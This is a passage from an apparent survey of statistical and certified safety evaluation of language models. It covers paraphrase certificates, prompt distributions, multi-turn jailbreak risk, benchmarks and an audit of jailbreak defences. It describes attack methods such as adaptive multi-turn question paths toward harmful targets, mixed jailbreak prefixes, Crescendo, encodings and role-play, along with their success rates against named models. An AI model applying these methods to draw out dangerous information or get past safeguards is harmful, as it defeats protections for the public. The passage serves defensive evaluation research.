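Depending on the definition, the compiler of a synonym list, the developer of an embedding model, the paraphraser or a judge decides whether a rewording keeps the meaning. Casadio and colleagues point out that similarity of meaning can be subjective and depend on context. They allowed adding a negation to questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, because "are you not a chatbot?" still asks what the user is talking to. They excluded this for medical questions, where it turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

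One way to avoid such disputes is to allow only changes that hardly anyone would think affect the meaning. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, consider random typing errors, invisible characters, markup and changes to a prompt's layout. For a set of m prompts, they prove that with probability at least 1 − φ a given output of the model moves by less than

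C + √(V · m / φ),

where C is the largest average shift for any of the prompts and V is a limit on the variance. For 100 prompts and φ = 0.05, the second term is about 45 standard deviations, so this version of the bound is very loose. Their experiments are on classification tasks, and the guarantee is for random changes, not for the worst typing error an attacker could find. It also excludes rewording in the ordinary sense.

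People can check a short list of paraphrases by hand. Pinneri and Louizos included refusals that people had written and verified. For the larger Llama Guard filter, "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average safety score of 0.976, close to the standard refusal's 0.999, but the two scores differed by 0.99 after at least one prompt. So bad paraphrases don't fully explain the filters' inconsistency, although a reader might question whether changing the subject means the same as declining to answer.

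For their larger collection, Pinneri and Louizos used one language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write the paraphrases and to judge which of them kept the meaning. They tested its judgments on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs the model called equivalent, 64% had a human rating of at least 4. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but the model then identified fewer than 7% of all the pairs rated at least 4. Some of the published paraphrases are hard to judge. For example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence allows authorised people in, so a different score may be reasonable.

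A certificate can become circular when a model decides which rewordings keep the meaning. Suppose people would accept 100 rewordings of a harmful request, and a safety filter misses 10 of them because it doesn't recognise the request in unusual wording. If the judge has the same weakness, it will classify those 10 as different in meaning and remove them from the family. The filter then catches all 90 remaining prompts, and the certificate reports no failures. The risk is greatest when the filter and the judge are the same model or were trained on similar data. An unrelated judge reduces the risk, but the certificate still depends on how that judge classifies meaning.

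## Probability distributions over prompts and conversations

An evaluator who can't say exactly which prompts make the same request can still write a program that generates prompts at random. The program defines a probability distribution over prompts, and a Clopper-Pearson interval bounds how often a system fails on samples from it. The calculation is the same for every distribution, so certificates of this kind differ mainly in the program and in the judge that decides which responses are failures.

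### Random prefixes

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to bias. Its method, LLMCert-B, starts with prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession. It puts the same random prefix before each prompt, and a detector compares the responses. The certificate bounds the probability that the detector finds no bias.

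They built three distributions over prefixes:

- The first produces a fixed number of tokens, each picked uniformly from the vocabulary.
- The second starts from a well-known jailbreak. The program keeps all its instructions, inserts instructions from other jailbreaks between them with a set probability, and then replaces a small share of the tokens at random.
- The third converts the same jailbreak to embeddings and adds uniform noise to every number. This requires access to the model's embeddings, and the result need not match any text a user could type.

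The choice among the three made a large difference for Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. Across 250 sets of prompts about professions, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased response were 92% and 100% with random tokens, 22% and 42% with mixed jailbreaks, and 30% and 52% with noise. Each certificate used 50 draws at 95% confidence, so the lower bound is only 93% even when none of the sampled responses is biased.

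The random-token distribution can generate every prefix of its length, including every jailbreak. But a particular 20-token prefix comes up only about once in 10^94 draws, so the high bounds for random tokens are very weak evidence of how the model responds to an attacker who searches for a prefix.

The mixtures can reveal problems near a prompt that looks safe. GPT-4's responses to the profession prompts were unbiased 99.9% of the time with the original jailbreak as the prefix, but the bounds averaged 80% to 96% with mixtures built around that jailbreak. Some other good results came from refusals, which the detector counts as unbiased because the model declines for every group alike.

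### Conversations built from a graph of questions

*Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to conversations. Its method, QRLLM, bounds the probability that a model reveals dangerous information at any point while answering five questions in a row.

Wang and colleagues took 68 harmful targets from HarmBench, a 2024 collection of harmful requests. Of these, 28 concern chemical and biological threats and 40 concern cybercrime. For each target, three language models named related people or books and wrote five milder questions about each. For a target about building an explosive device, for example, the person could be Alfred Nobel, and a question could ask about his main contribution to history. The researchers kept 20 people or books, and therefore 100 questions, per target.

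The questions form a graph in which an edge joins two questions if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is between 0.4 and 0.8, so linked questions are related but not near-duplicates. A conversation consists of five different questions, and at each turn the model sees the earlier questions and its responses to them.

QRLLM has three ways of picking the questions. The simplest ignores the edges and picks five at random. The second follows a path through the graph, picking the last question first and working backwards. At each step it chooses uniformly among the unused neighbours of the question it has just picked. The last question can be any of the 100 in one version, while in the other its similarity to the harmful target must fall in the same range of 0.4 to 0.8.

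The third way adapts to the model's responses. If the model answers a question, the program gives a weight of 2.5 to neighbours that are at least as similar to the target as the current question, and a weight of 1 to the others. If the model refuses, the less similar neighbours get the weight of 2.5 and the others get 1. Suppose the current question has ten unused neighbours, four more similar to the target and six less similar. After an answer, the program moves to one of the four more similar neighbours with probability 10/16, or 62.5%. After a refusal, that probability is 4/19, or about 21%.

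For the random selection only, Wang and colleagues also put jailbreak text before each question with probability 0.2. They assemble the text from the instructions of several jailbreaks, much as LLMCert-B does. About 67% of the conversations contain such text at least once.

GPT-4o judges whether each response reveals the target information, and a conversation counts as a failure if any of its five responses is flagged. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses, independently of each other, almost 10% of harmless conversations would count as failures. The intervals account for sampling error but not for errors by the judge.

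### Results for five models

Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each target and each distribution, using models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds on the probability of a failure, rounded to whole percentages, at 95% confidence for each target.

| Model and subject | Random questions, some jailbreak text | Path, any last question | Path, last question near target | Adaptive |
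|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, chemical and biological | 55–82% | 22–50% | 23–51% | 21–49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, chemical and biological | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–11% |
| gpt-oss-120b, chemical and biological | 3–21% | 7–29% | 5–24% | 10–34% |
| Mistral Large, chemical and biological | 55–82% | 32–61% | 43–72% | 45–74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chemical and biological | 21–49% | 12–36% | 20–46% | 15–40% |
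| DeepSeek-R1, cybercrime | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, cybercrime | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b, cybercrime | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Mistral Large, cybercrime | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, cybercrime | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |

Because these are medians, the lower bound on the share of conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 fails is at least 72% for about half of the cybercrime targets, but not necessarily for the rest. With 40 targets, up to two of the 95% intervals can be expected to miss the true probability.

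Changing only the distribution can shift a single model's bounds so far that the old and new intervals don't overlap. For DeepSeek-R1 and chemical or biological targets, the interval falls from 55–82% with random questions and jailbreak text to 21–49% with adaptive questions. For gpt-oss-120b and cybercrime, the same change raises the interval from 9–31% to 32–61%.

How the models compare also depends on how the questions are chosen. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large have identical intervals for chemical and biological targets when the questions are random, but Mistral Large does clearly worse when they are adaptive. Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest bounds throughout, although its interval for cybercrime rises from 3–21% to 20–47% when the questions follow a path that ends near the target.

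Wang and colleagues conclude that jailbreak text works mainly on the weaker models, while related questions work better on the safer ones. The table only partly supports this, because the random questions are unrelated and some also carry jailbreak text, and there is no column for random questions without jailbreak text. A separate test on one target does support the conclusion about jailbreak text. As the probability of jailbreak text rose, DeepSeek-R1's bounds rose too, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed near zero. The claim that a harmful last question consistently makes a path more effective is too strong, since for chemical and biological targets it lowered gpt-oss-120b's interval and left Claude's unchanged.

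The adaptive column also compares models on different distributions. Refusals affect which questions are chosen, so each model's certificate covers the conversations that its own refusals produce. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about 15% of the time and gpt-oss-120b about 20%. If a developer retrains a model to refuse more often, the distribution changes along with the failure rate.

Wang and colleagues found two patterns when they read the failed conversations. Models often refused a harmful question on its own but answered it after several other questions, even unrelated ones. Earlier turns also helped a model infer what the user wanted, so a vague follow-up could draw out specific information. In a test on one target, longer conversations had higher failure rates.

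They also compared the certificates with simpler tests. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of target and distribution. We should expect some difference because a conversation has five chances to fail. If each question failed 10% of the time, independently, 41% of conversations would fail. Compared with the original five-question sequences about one person or book, the lower bound was higher by that margin in only 22 of the 160 combinations.

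### What a 40% lower bound says about the number of conversations

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of certification with an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability of a catastrophic response. They say this implies that at least 40% of all sequences in the distribution, of which there can be up to 100^5, can lead to such a response. That inference holds if every sequence is equally likely, but in general a 40% probability doesn't mean that 40% of the sequences can lead to a catastrophic response.

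A graph with four questions is enough to show the difference. Question A is linked to B, C and D, there are no other edges, and a conversation has two questions, so there are six possible paths. As in QRLLM, the program picks the last question uniformly and then picks one of its neighbours as the first.

| Path | Probability of the last question | Probability of the first, given the last | Probability of the path |
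|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| A then C | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| A then D | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B then A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| C then A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| D then A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

Suppose the model always fails on "A then B" and "A then C" and never on the others. The failure probability is 50%, and with enough samples an evaluator would certify a lower bound above 40%. Yet only two of the six paths (33%) fail, and those two make up only 17% of the 12 ordered pairs of different questions, linked or not.

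A weaker statement is true for any distribution. If no sequence has a probability above m, a failure probability of at least 0.4 requires at least 0.4/m sequences that can fail. In the example, m is 1/4 and 0.4/m is 1.6, so at least two sequences can fail.

None of the four distributions in Wang and colleagues' results is uniform over the conversations it generates. The random selection comes closest, because without jailbreak text it would give the same probability to each of the 9,034,502,400 ordered selections of five different questions from 100. With the jailbreak text, a 40% lower bound on the probability of failure still means that, for at least 40% of these selections, some combination of added text and random response would lead to a failure. For the paths and the adaptive selection, the bound does not determine this share.

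### The effect of the weights

Choosing a distribution largely means deciding how much weight to give each kind of prompt. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of ordinary questions, 5% of suspicious requests, and 40% of skilled attacks. Its overall failure rate is the average of these three rates, weighted by each kind's share of the distribution.

| Weights (ordinary, suspicious, attack) | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
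|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.09% + 0.45% + 0.40% | 0.94% |
| 89%, 9%, 2% | 0.089% + 0.45% + 0.80% | 1.34% |
| One third each | 45.1% / 3 | 15.0% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 40% | 40% |

All four figures are correct for the same system. The first row might describe a chat service's daily traffic, and the last describes what an attacker experiences. An evaluator who chose the weights after seeing the three rates could report any figure from 0.1% to 40%.

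The second row shows that moving one percentage point of the traffic from ordinary questions to skilled attacks raises the overall rate by about 0.4 points. Moving one point of traffic can never change the overall rate by more than one point, which would happen if the system never failed on the old prompts and always failed on the new ones. A certificate therefore remains useful after a small change in traffic, as long as someone can put a limit on the change. But even a small change can matter when the certified rate is small. If the certified bound is 0.1%, one point of new traffic could raise the true rate to 1.1%, 11 times the bound.

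Rare types are also hard to measure. If an evaluator draws 300 prompts with the weights in the first row, about three will be skilled attacks, and there is a 5% chance that none will be. The interval for the overall rate is still valid, but the sample provides almost no information about the attacks. An evaluator can instead sample each type separately and publish three upper bounds. If the evaluator divides the permitted error among them, a reader can weight the bounds to get a valid bound for any mix of users.

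### A language for prompt distributions

If results depend so much on the distribution, a certificate should include an exact description of it. Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos, a programming language for writing such descriptions. They argue that earlier certificates described their distributions informally or embedded them in custom scripts, which makes the distributions hard to check, change or reuse.

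A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes and edges contain text. The nodes might be questions in a conversation, facts about diseases or objects in a traffic scene. The program samples part of the graph node by node, under constraints the programmer sets, and inserts the text into a template to make a prompt. For images, it passes the description to another tool. It then sends the prompt to the model, applies the judge and gives the result to a statistical certifier.

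Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote QRLLM's path distribution in this form, with questions as nodes and rules for choosing each neighbour. The programmer supplies relative weights, such as 2.5 and 1, and the language turns them into probabilities. It also ensures that the samples are independent, as the Clopper-Pearson interval requires. In QRLLM each sample is a whole conversation, and the five questions within it depend on each other.

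Lumos has also been used to write new certificates. For driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as input, had at most a 10% chance of giving a safe response. The same method gave a lower bound of 24% on the chance that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would reveal private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certification of this kind the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments. That may be true for the distributions they consider, with access only to a model's responses. Erase-and-check gives a stronger guarantee over its own family of prompts, but only for a filter. In Lumos, the programmer still chooses the distribution, but it is easier to see which one was chosen and to rerun the test with another.

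### Randomness in the response

Both the prompt and the model's response are random. QRLLM runs each sampled conversation once, so its failure rate doesn't separate the two sources of randomness. A rate of 40% could mean that 40% of the conversations always fail and the rest never do, or that every conversation fails 40% of the time.

An attacker on the first system has to find one of the conversations that fail, because repeating the others doesn't help. On the second, repeating any conversation ten times produces at least one harmful response with probability 99.4%. An evaluator has to examine the responses to each prompt separately to tell the two systems apart.

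*BEAVER* describes a way to do this for models whose next-token probabilities are available. The method explores the possible responses to one prompt as a tree, in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At each step, the method takes the most probable partial response and runs the model once to find the probability of every possible next token. When a response is complete, the method applies a fixed rule to classify it as acceptable or not.

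Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.60, the unacceptable ones 0.15, and the unexplored branches the remaining 0.25. The probability of an acceptable response is then between 0.60 and 0.85, whatever the unexplored branches contain. These bounds hold with certainty, and further exploration can only tighten them. *BEAVER* calls a prompt risky if the probability of an unacceptable response is above 10%, so this prompt is already certified as risky.

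Ordinary sampling is slower than the tree search because it often repeats responses. In a test with 300 prompts meant to elicit toxic text, the tree search certified 281 as risky for Gemma-3-12B, using about 595 runs of the model per prompt. A sampling method that also added up the probabilities of distinct responses certified 52, using about 2,166 runs per prompt.

The evaluator can combine these bounds with random sampling of prompts. In the toxicity test, each prompt consisted of a text to continue and a random adversarial instruction, and it counted as risky if it produced a toxic response more than 10% of the time. At 95% confidence, the certified lower bound on the share of risky prompts was between 83% and 90% for three of the five models, and 14% and 26% for the two Qwen3 models. A share of at least 83% implies an overall rate of toxic responses above 8.3%, but the overall rate alone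 would not show how the failures are spread over the prompts.

Prompts whose bounds are too wide to show whether they are risky count as not risky. This keeps the lower bound on the share of risky prompts valid, but the true share may exceed the interval's upper end. To certify that a model is mostly safe, an evaluator would have to count the prompts certified as safe.

Reasoning models add another source of randomness because they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *BEAVER* samples the chain and then bounds the probability of each kind of answer that could follow it. In the toxicity test with two reasoning models, 5.8% and 3.0% of the chains that contained a decision to refuse led to answers certified as risky. A judge that read only the reasoning would have counted these as refusals.

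The method works best for short responses. Responses in these tests were limited to 16 or 32 tokens, and a prompt in the toxicity test took about two minutes. A full answer to a harmful request can run to hundreds of tokens, and the number of branches grows with response length.

### Very rare harmful responses

When a harmful response is very unlikely, sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero. Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but look for harmful responses first. They take the average difference between the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses as a direction associated with harm. The search then favours partial responses that are probable and well aligned with that direction. Whenever the search finds a harmful response, it adds that response's probability to the lower bound.

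If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less of the harmful probability, but the bound still holds. For one request about explosives, sampling from Llama 3.2 3B produced no harmful response within a budget of 1,000 tokens, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to 0.052. With the same budget, the search proved that this probability was at least 4.25 × 10^-7, or about one in 2.4 million. The judge counted a response as harmful if it mentioned any of three chemical names.

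The true probability could be anywhere between those two numbers, which are very far apart. The search proves that the model is not perfectly safe on this prompt, but without an upper bound on the probability, it can't establish whether the model is safe enough.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare failures occur by generating responses with an unsafe version of the model and weighting each failure by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful response with probability 0.1 and the real model with probability 0.0001, each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a failure. On average this gives the correct rate, with far fewer samples than sampling from the real model would need. Nazeri and colleagues point out that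 the result is an estimate without a guarantee. Angell and colleagues tested only single prompts, and note that for conversations they would also have to model how a user replies.

### Guarantees over several turns

A conversation certificate could also start from a guarantee for a single turn. Suppose that, from any safe point in a conversation and for any permitted message, the next turn is safe with probability at least p. Then k turns in a row are safe with probability at least p^k. The turns need not be independent, because the bound p holds after any safe history, even if the attacker chooses each message in response to earlier turns.

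| Safe probability per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.951 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.605 |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.599 | 0.358 | 0.077 |

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound. It also shows that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because in a system where every turn is safe with probability p regardless of what the user writes, the probability of k safe turns is exactly p^k.

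Multiplying per-turn bounds can give the same result as bounding whole conversations directly. Suppose an evaluator samples 100 conversations of ten turns and sees no failure. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the probability that a conversation is safe is 0.05^(1/100), or about 97%. If the 1,000 turns were independent and equally risky, the bound for one turn would be 0.05^(1/1000), and its tenth power is also about 97%. Most of the looseness in the multiplied bound comes from requiring p to hold at the worst point of any conversation and for the worst permitted message. QRLLM avoids that requirement by sampling whole conversations, but its result applies only to the distribution and conversation length it samples.

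Liu and colleagues propose two assumptions that might slow the decline. The first is that a conversation stays on one kind of topic most of the time. They group conversations into clusters by their embeddings and assume that a turn within a cluster is safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ, while a turn that moves to another cluster is safe with a probability of at least γ. If the clusters don't overlap and the conversation changes cluster at most τ times, the bound is

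(1 − δ)^(k − τ) · γ^τ.

In the paper's example, 20 turns with three changes of cluster, δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.7 give a bound of 0.243. The paper compares this with the plain product for p = 0.9, which is 0.9^20 = 0.122. But p also covers the turns that change cluster, so if 0.7 is the true worst case for those turns, p is at most 0.7 and the plain product is at most 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. The assumption then improves the bound far more than the example suggests, and it does so by excluding conversations from the family. If an attacker can change the subject at every turn, the bound falls back to 0.7^20.

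The second assumption, safety persistence, is that each turn has a probability of at least β of being safe and also keeping a set share of the conversation's remaining distance from becoming unsafe. This gives a bound of β^k, which Liu and colleagues present as an improvement when β is greater than p. Under their own definitions, β can't be greater than p, because every turn that is safe and keeps its distance is also a safe turn, and both probabilities have to hold for every safe state and every attacker. Their estimates for Llama 2 are 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, a difference that sampling error could easily explain.

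Combining the assumptions does not help either, because the combined formula equals the bound for few topic changes multiplied by β^τ and so can never exceed that bound. However, Liu and colleagues report 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the topic bound alone, for five turns with Llama 2.

The experiments also don't match the theory, which needs the worst result over all permitted messages (those within five character edits of a reference message). Liu and colleagues instead tried 100 random edits per cluster and used the share of safe responses. That share measures how the model handles an average typing error, but an attacker would look for the edits that do the most damage.

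Liu and colleagues report a bound of 0.55 for five turns with GPT-4o and 0.32 for ten. As evidence for the bounds, they ran conversations that moved gradually from harmless questions to a harmful one, modeled on an attack called Crescendo. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of the five-turn conversations and 62% of the ten-turn ones. But these conversations followed fixed templates, while the original Crescendo attack adapts each message to the model's last response. They also cite near-perfect success for the original attack against deployed models in fewer than ten turns. If it did as well against GPT-4o, the share of safe conversations would be close to zero, far below both bounds. The theorem would still be correct, because it applies only to attackers limited to five character edits, not to those who write entirely new messages.

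## Known attacks as the family, and attacks that fall outside it

An evaluator can build the family from attacks that people have already used on language models, rather than define it in the abstract. Red-teaming benchmarks, in which testers act as attackers, apply a list of known attacks to a set of harmful requests and report the attack success rate.

### Types of attack

Benchmarks usually sort attacks by the kind of change they make. Most of the five common types fall largely outside the families for which researchers have proved certificates.

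| Type | What the attacker does | Do the certified families cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | Adds tokens found by a computer search | Yes, if the string is within the limit on added tokens |
| Automated rewriting | Has a language model reword the request, often in response to refusals | Rarely, because most of the tokens change |
| Role-play | Puts the request inside a story or gives the model a persona | Only if the request stays intact and the limit allows for the whole story |
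| Encoding or translation | Writes the request in a code or another language | No, because almost every token changes |
| Many turns | Spreads the request over a conversation | Only as a random draw from a stated distribution |

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, propose a stricter classification that divides single-prompt attacks into four groups: changes of wording that keep the meaning, encodings, open instructions or role-play, and prompts assembled from rearranged pieces. They assign each prompt to exactly one group, based on its main mechanism, so that different organisations count attacks the same way.

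These groups do not match the certified families. The first group contains optimised suffixes, which erase-and-check can remove, and paraphrases, which it cannot. The group's overall success rate therefore doesn't show how much a certificate for added text would help.

The mix of attacks affects the overall result, just as the weights do in a distribution of prompts. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classifies conversations from a red-teaming challenge into seven families. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the conversations, and success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for a family labelled data poisoning.

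A detector can have a good average and still miss one family of attacks completely. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns about this for AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. Suppose a detector ranks 95% of attacks above every harmless prompt but cannot tell the other 5%, which form one family, from harmless prompts at all. Its AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, which looks excellent, but an attacker who uses the missed family will nearly always get through.

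### How benchmarks choose and update their lists

According to MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, organisations have been testing different sets of attacks without stating clearly what those sets are. Maple and colleagues, who developed their classification for the consortium, therefore set rules for which attacks to include. They searched four research databases and public lists for work from 2015 to 2025, and kept attacks that fit in one prompt and were described in enough detail to classify. A separate rule admits attacks that quickly become prominent, for example through press coverage or use by other red teams. These rules make the selection easier to check, but someone still has to notice an attack before it can be included.

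The consortium's current version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), appeared in October 2026. Like its predecessor, it compares a system's responses to plain harmful requests with its responses to the same requests under attack, and it covers only single prompts. MLCommons tested 39 systems with version 0.5, and none scored better under attack than on the plain requests.

MLCommons does not publish the attack strings, to prevent misuse, and plans regular updates. JBDistill regenerates its prompts so models are less likely to have seen them in training, while SORRY-Bench restricts access to its prompts and numbers its versions. Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder for developers to train against them, but outsiders then can't check which prompts are on the list. A public list becomes outdated quickly, and a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks already marks JailbreakBench, which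 Chao and colleagues released in 2024, as saturated.

Updating a list of known attacks keeps it relevant but changes the family, so a score on one version does not carry over to the next, even if the model stays the same.

### Testing a sample of attacks

A test on a fixed list of attacks, like a test on a fixed list of paraphrases, gives no guarantee for any other prompt, and an attacker can create a prompt outside the list by changing a single word. Some benchmarks therefore combine known techniques into new attacks, which produces far more prompts than anyone can run.

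*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, builds its attacks from 67 techniques: 23 that can carry a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations such as an encoding, and 6 follow-up messages. These have more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as biological threats or cybercrime. The table gives the results for four models they tested in the summer of 2026.

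| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Both columns use the same techniques. For Grok 4.5, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 77% because an experienced person chose the combinations.

The zeros in the random column can support a distributional certificate. With no universal jailbreak in 1,000 draws, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence. This bound applies to the distribution that was sampled, which gave each of the 23 request-carrying techniques about the same share. It does not limit how many of the 100 million combinations are universal jailbreaks. If every combination had been equally likely, the bound would still have allowed up to 300,000. The test could also miss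 some jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it if fewer than four succeeded, and their automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful responses that people had identified. The zeros in the expert column give no such bound, because the expert did not choose at random.

FAR.AI describes the result for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety" in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and plans to revise the list as attacks change.

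The list also leaves out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because they would cost too much to run at this scale. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes such attacks. Across the two attack families it ran on all its targets, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Three families based on feedback or persuasion produced 97% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5. The two sets of results are compatible, because a single success is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. The strongest family also differed between models, so a list tuned to one model may understate the risk for the next.

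### The August 2026 audit

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences against semantic attacks. They took 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, along with some of their own. The prompts relied on role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. The researchers ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, first without a defence and then with each of five defences. They tested the sixth defence, which monitors conversations, on separate four-turn attacks. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, and three people checked some of its labels.

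Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption behind each defence and predicted what would happen if semantic attacks violated it:

- With SmoothLLM, which changes random characters and takes a vote, attack success would stay at the undefended level or rise.
- With erase-and-check, which looks for the original request by deleting text, success would be the same at every erase length.
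- Self-denoised smoothing, which masks words and fills them in, would rebuild the attack.
- Semantic smoothing, which rewords the prompt, would keep the harmful intent.
- A perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, would detect almost nothing.
- The conversation monitor would raise few alarms, or raise them too late.

The next table gives the attack success rates for single prompts, in per cent.

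| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
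| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

The means changed little, broadly as predicted. The mean for erase-and-check was 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The perplexity filter's detector did not fire at any of its five thresholds.

However, the means combine models with very different results. Four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so no defence could improve their results. Erase-and-check lowered average attack success on the other two from 40% to 31.5%, but small rises on three of the resistant models cancelled this out in the overall mean.

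Those rises are hard to explain. Erase-and-check, as Kumar and colleagues designed it, either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't increase the number of harmful requests a model answers. Yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% (0 of 100) to 11%. If the true rates were equal, a difference that large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The audit also reports 283 erase-and-check records in which every erased version was unsafe, and counts 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" was the filter's label, the certified procedure would have rejected all 283, because it rejects a prompt when the filter flags even one version. Pratap and colleagues may therefore have tested something other than the procedure in the theorem, so the erase-and-check column is weak evidence about that defence.

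The best-known result is that SmoothLLM raised attack success on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typing errors leave the story intact but disturb the wording that the model has learned to refuse. If the defence had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. But the table contains 30 comparisons with the undefended models, and the researchers did not correct for that, so one such result would not be surprising. Self-denoised smoothing produced the largest change, halving the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%, which is too large a difference to be explained by the number of comparisons.

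The full audit has 13,800 records, but many reuse the same prompts at different settings. Another 6,000 come from testing the conversation monitor against attacks that split a harmful request over four turns. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of these conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the conversations where the attack succeeded, and in 15.1% of those where it failed.

The 42.1% is not comparable with the single-prompt figures, because the attacks were different and the audit gives no rate for the same conversations without the monitor. The audit does show that a model's refusal of single prompts is poor evidence that it will refuse harmful requests in conversations. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 prompts when undefended but gave harmful responses in 75.7% of the conversations. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, recommends a manual review of any model whose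 results in the two settings differ by more than 15 percentage points.

The audit's prompts lie outside the families that the guarantees for erase-and-check and SmoothLLM cover, so its results do not refute any theorem. The prompts came from public sources and nobody had adapted them to the defences. The results are therefore roughly what someone might achieve by copying a prompt, and a determined attacker could do better.

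### Attacks adapted to the defence

Papers on new defences often use one fixed list of attack prompts. *TERM* (2026), for example, tests every defence on the same prompts from seven attack methods. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out attacks designed for a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

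The adaptive search that Chen and colleagues used to defeat Self-reminder worked equally well on other defences without randomness. They tested four in all, a perplexity filter and three methods that add protective text to the prompt, each on three open models. The refusal rate fell to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations and to 2% in the other. They point out that real attackers usually know less about the system, so such defences can still have practical value.

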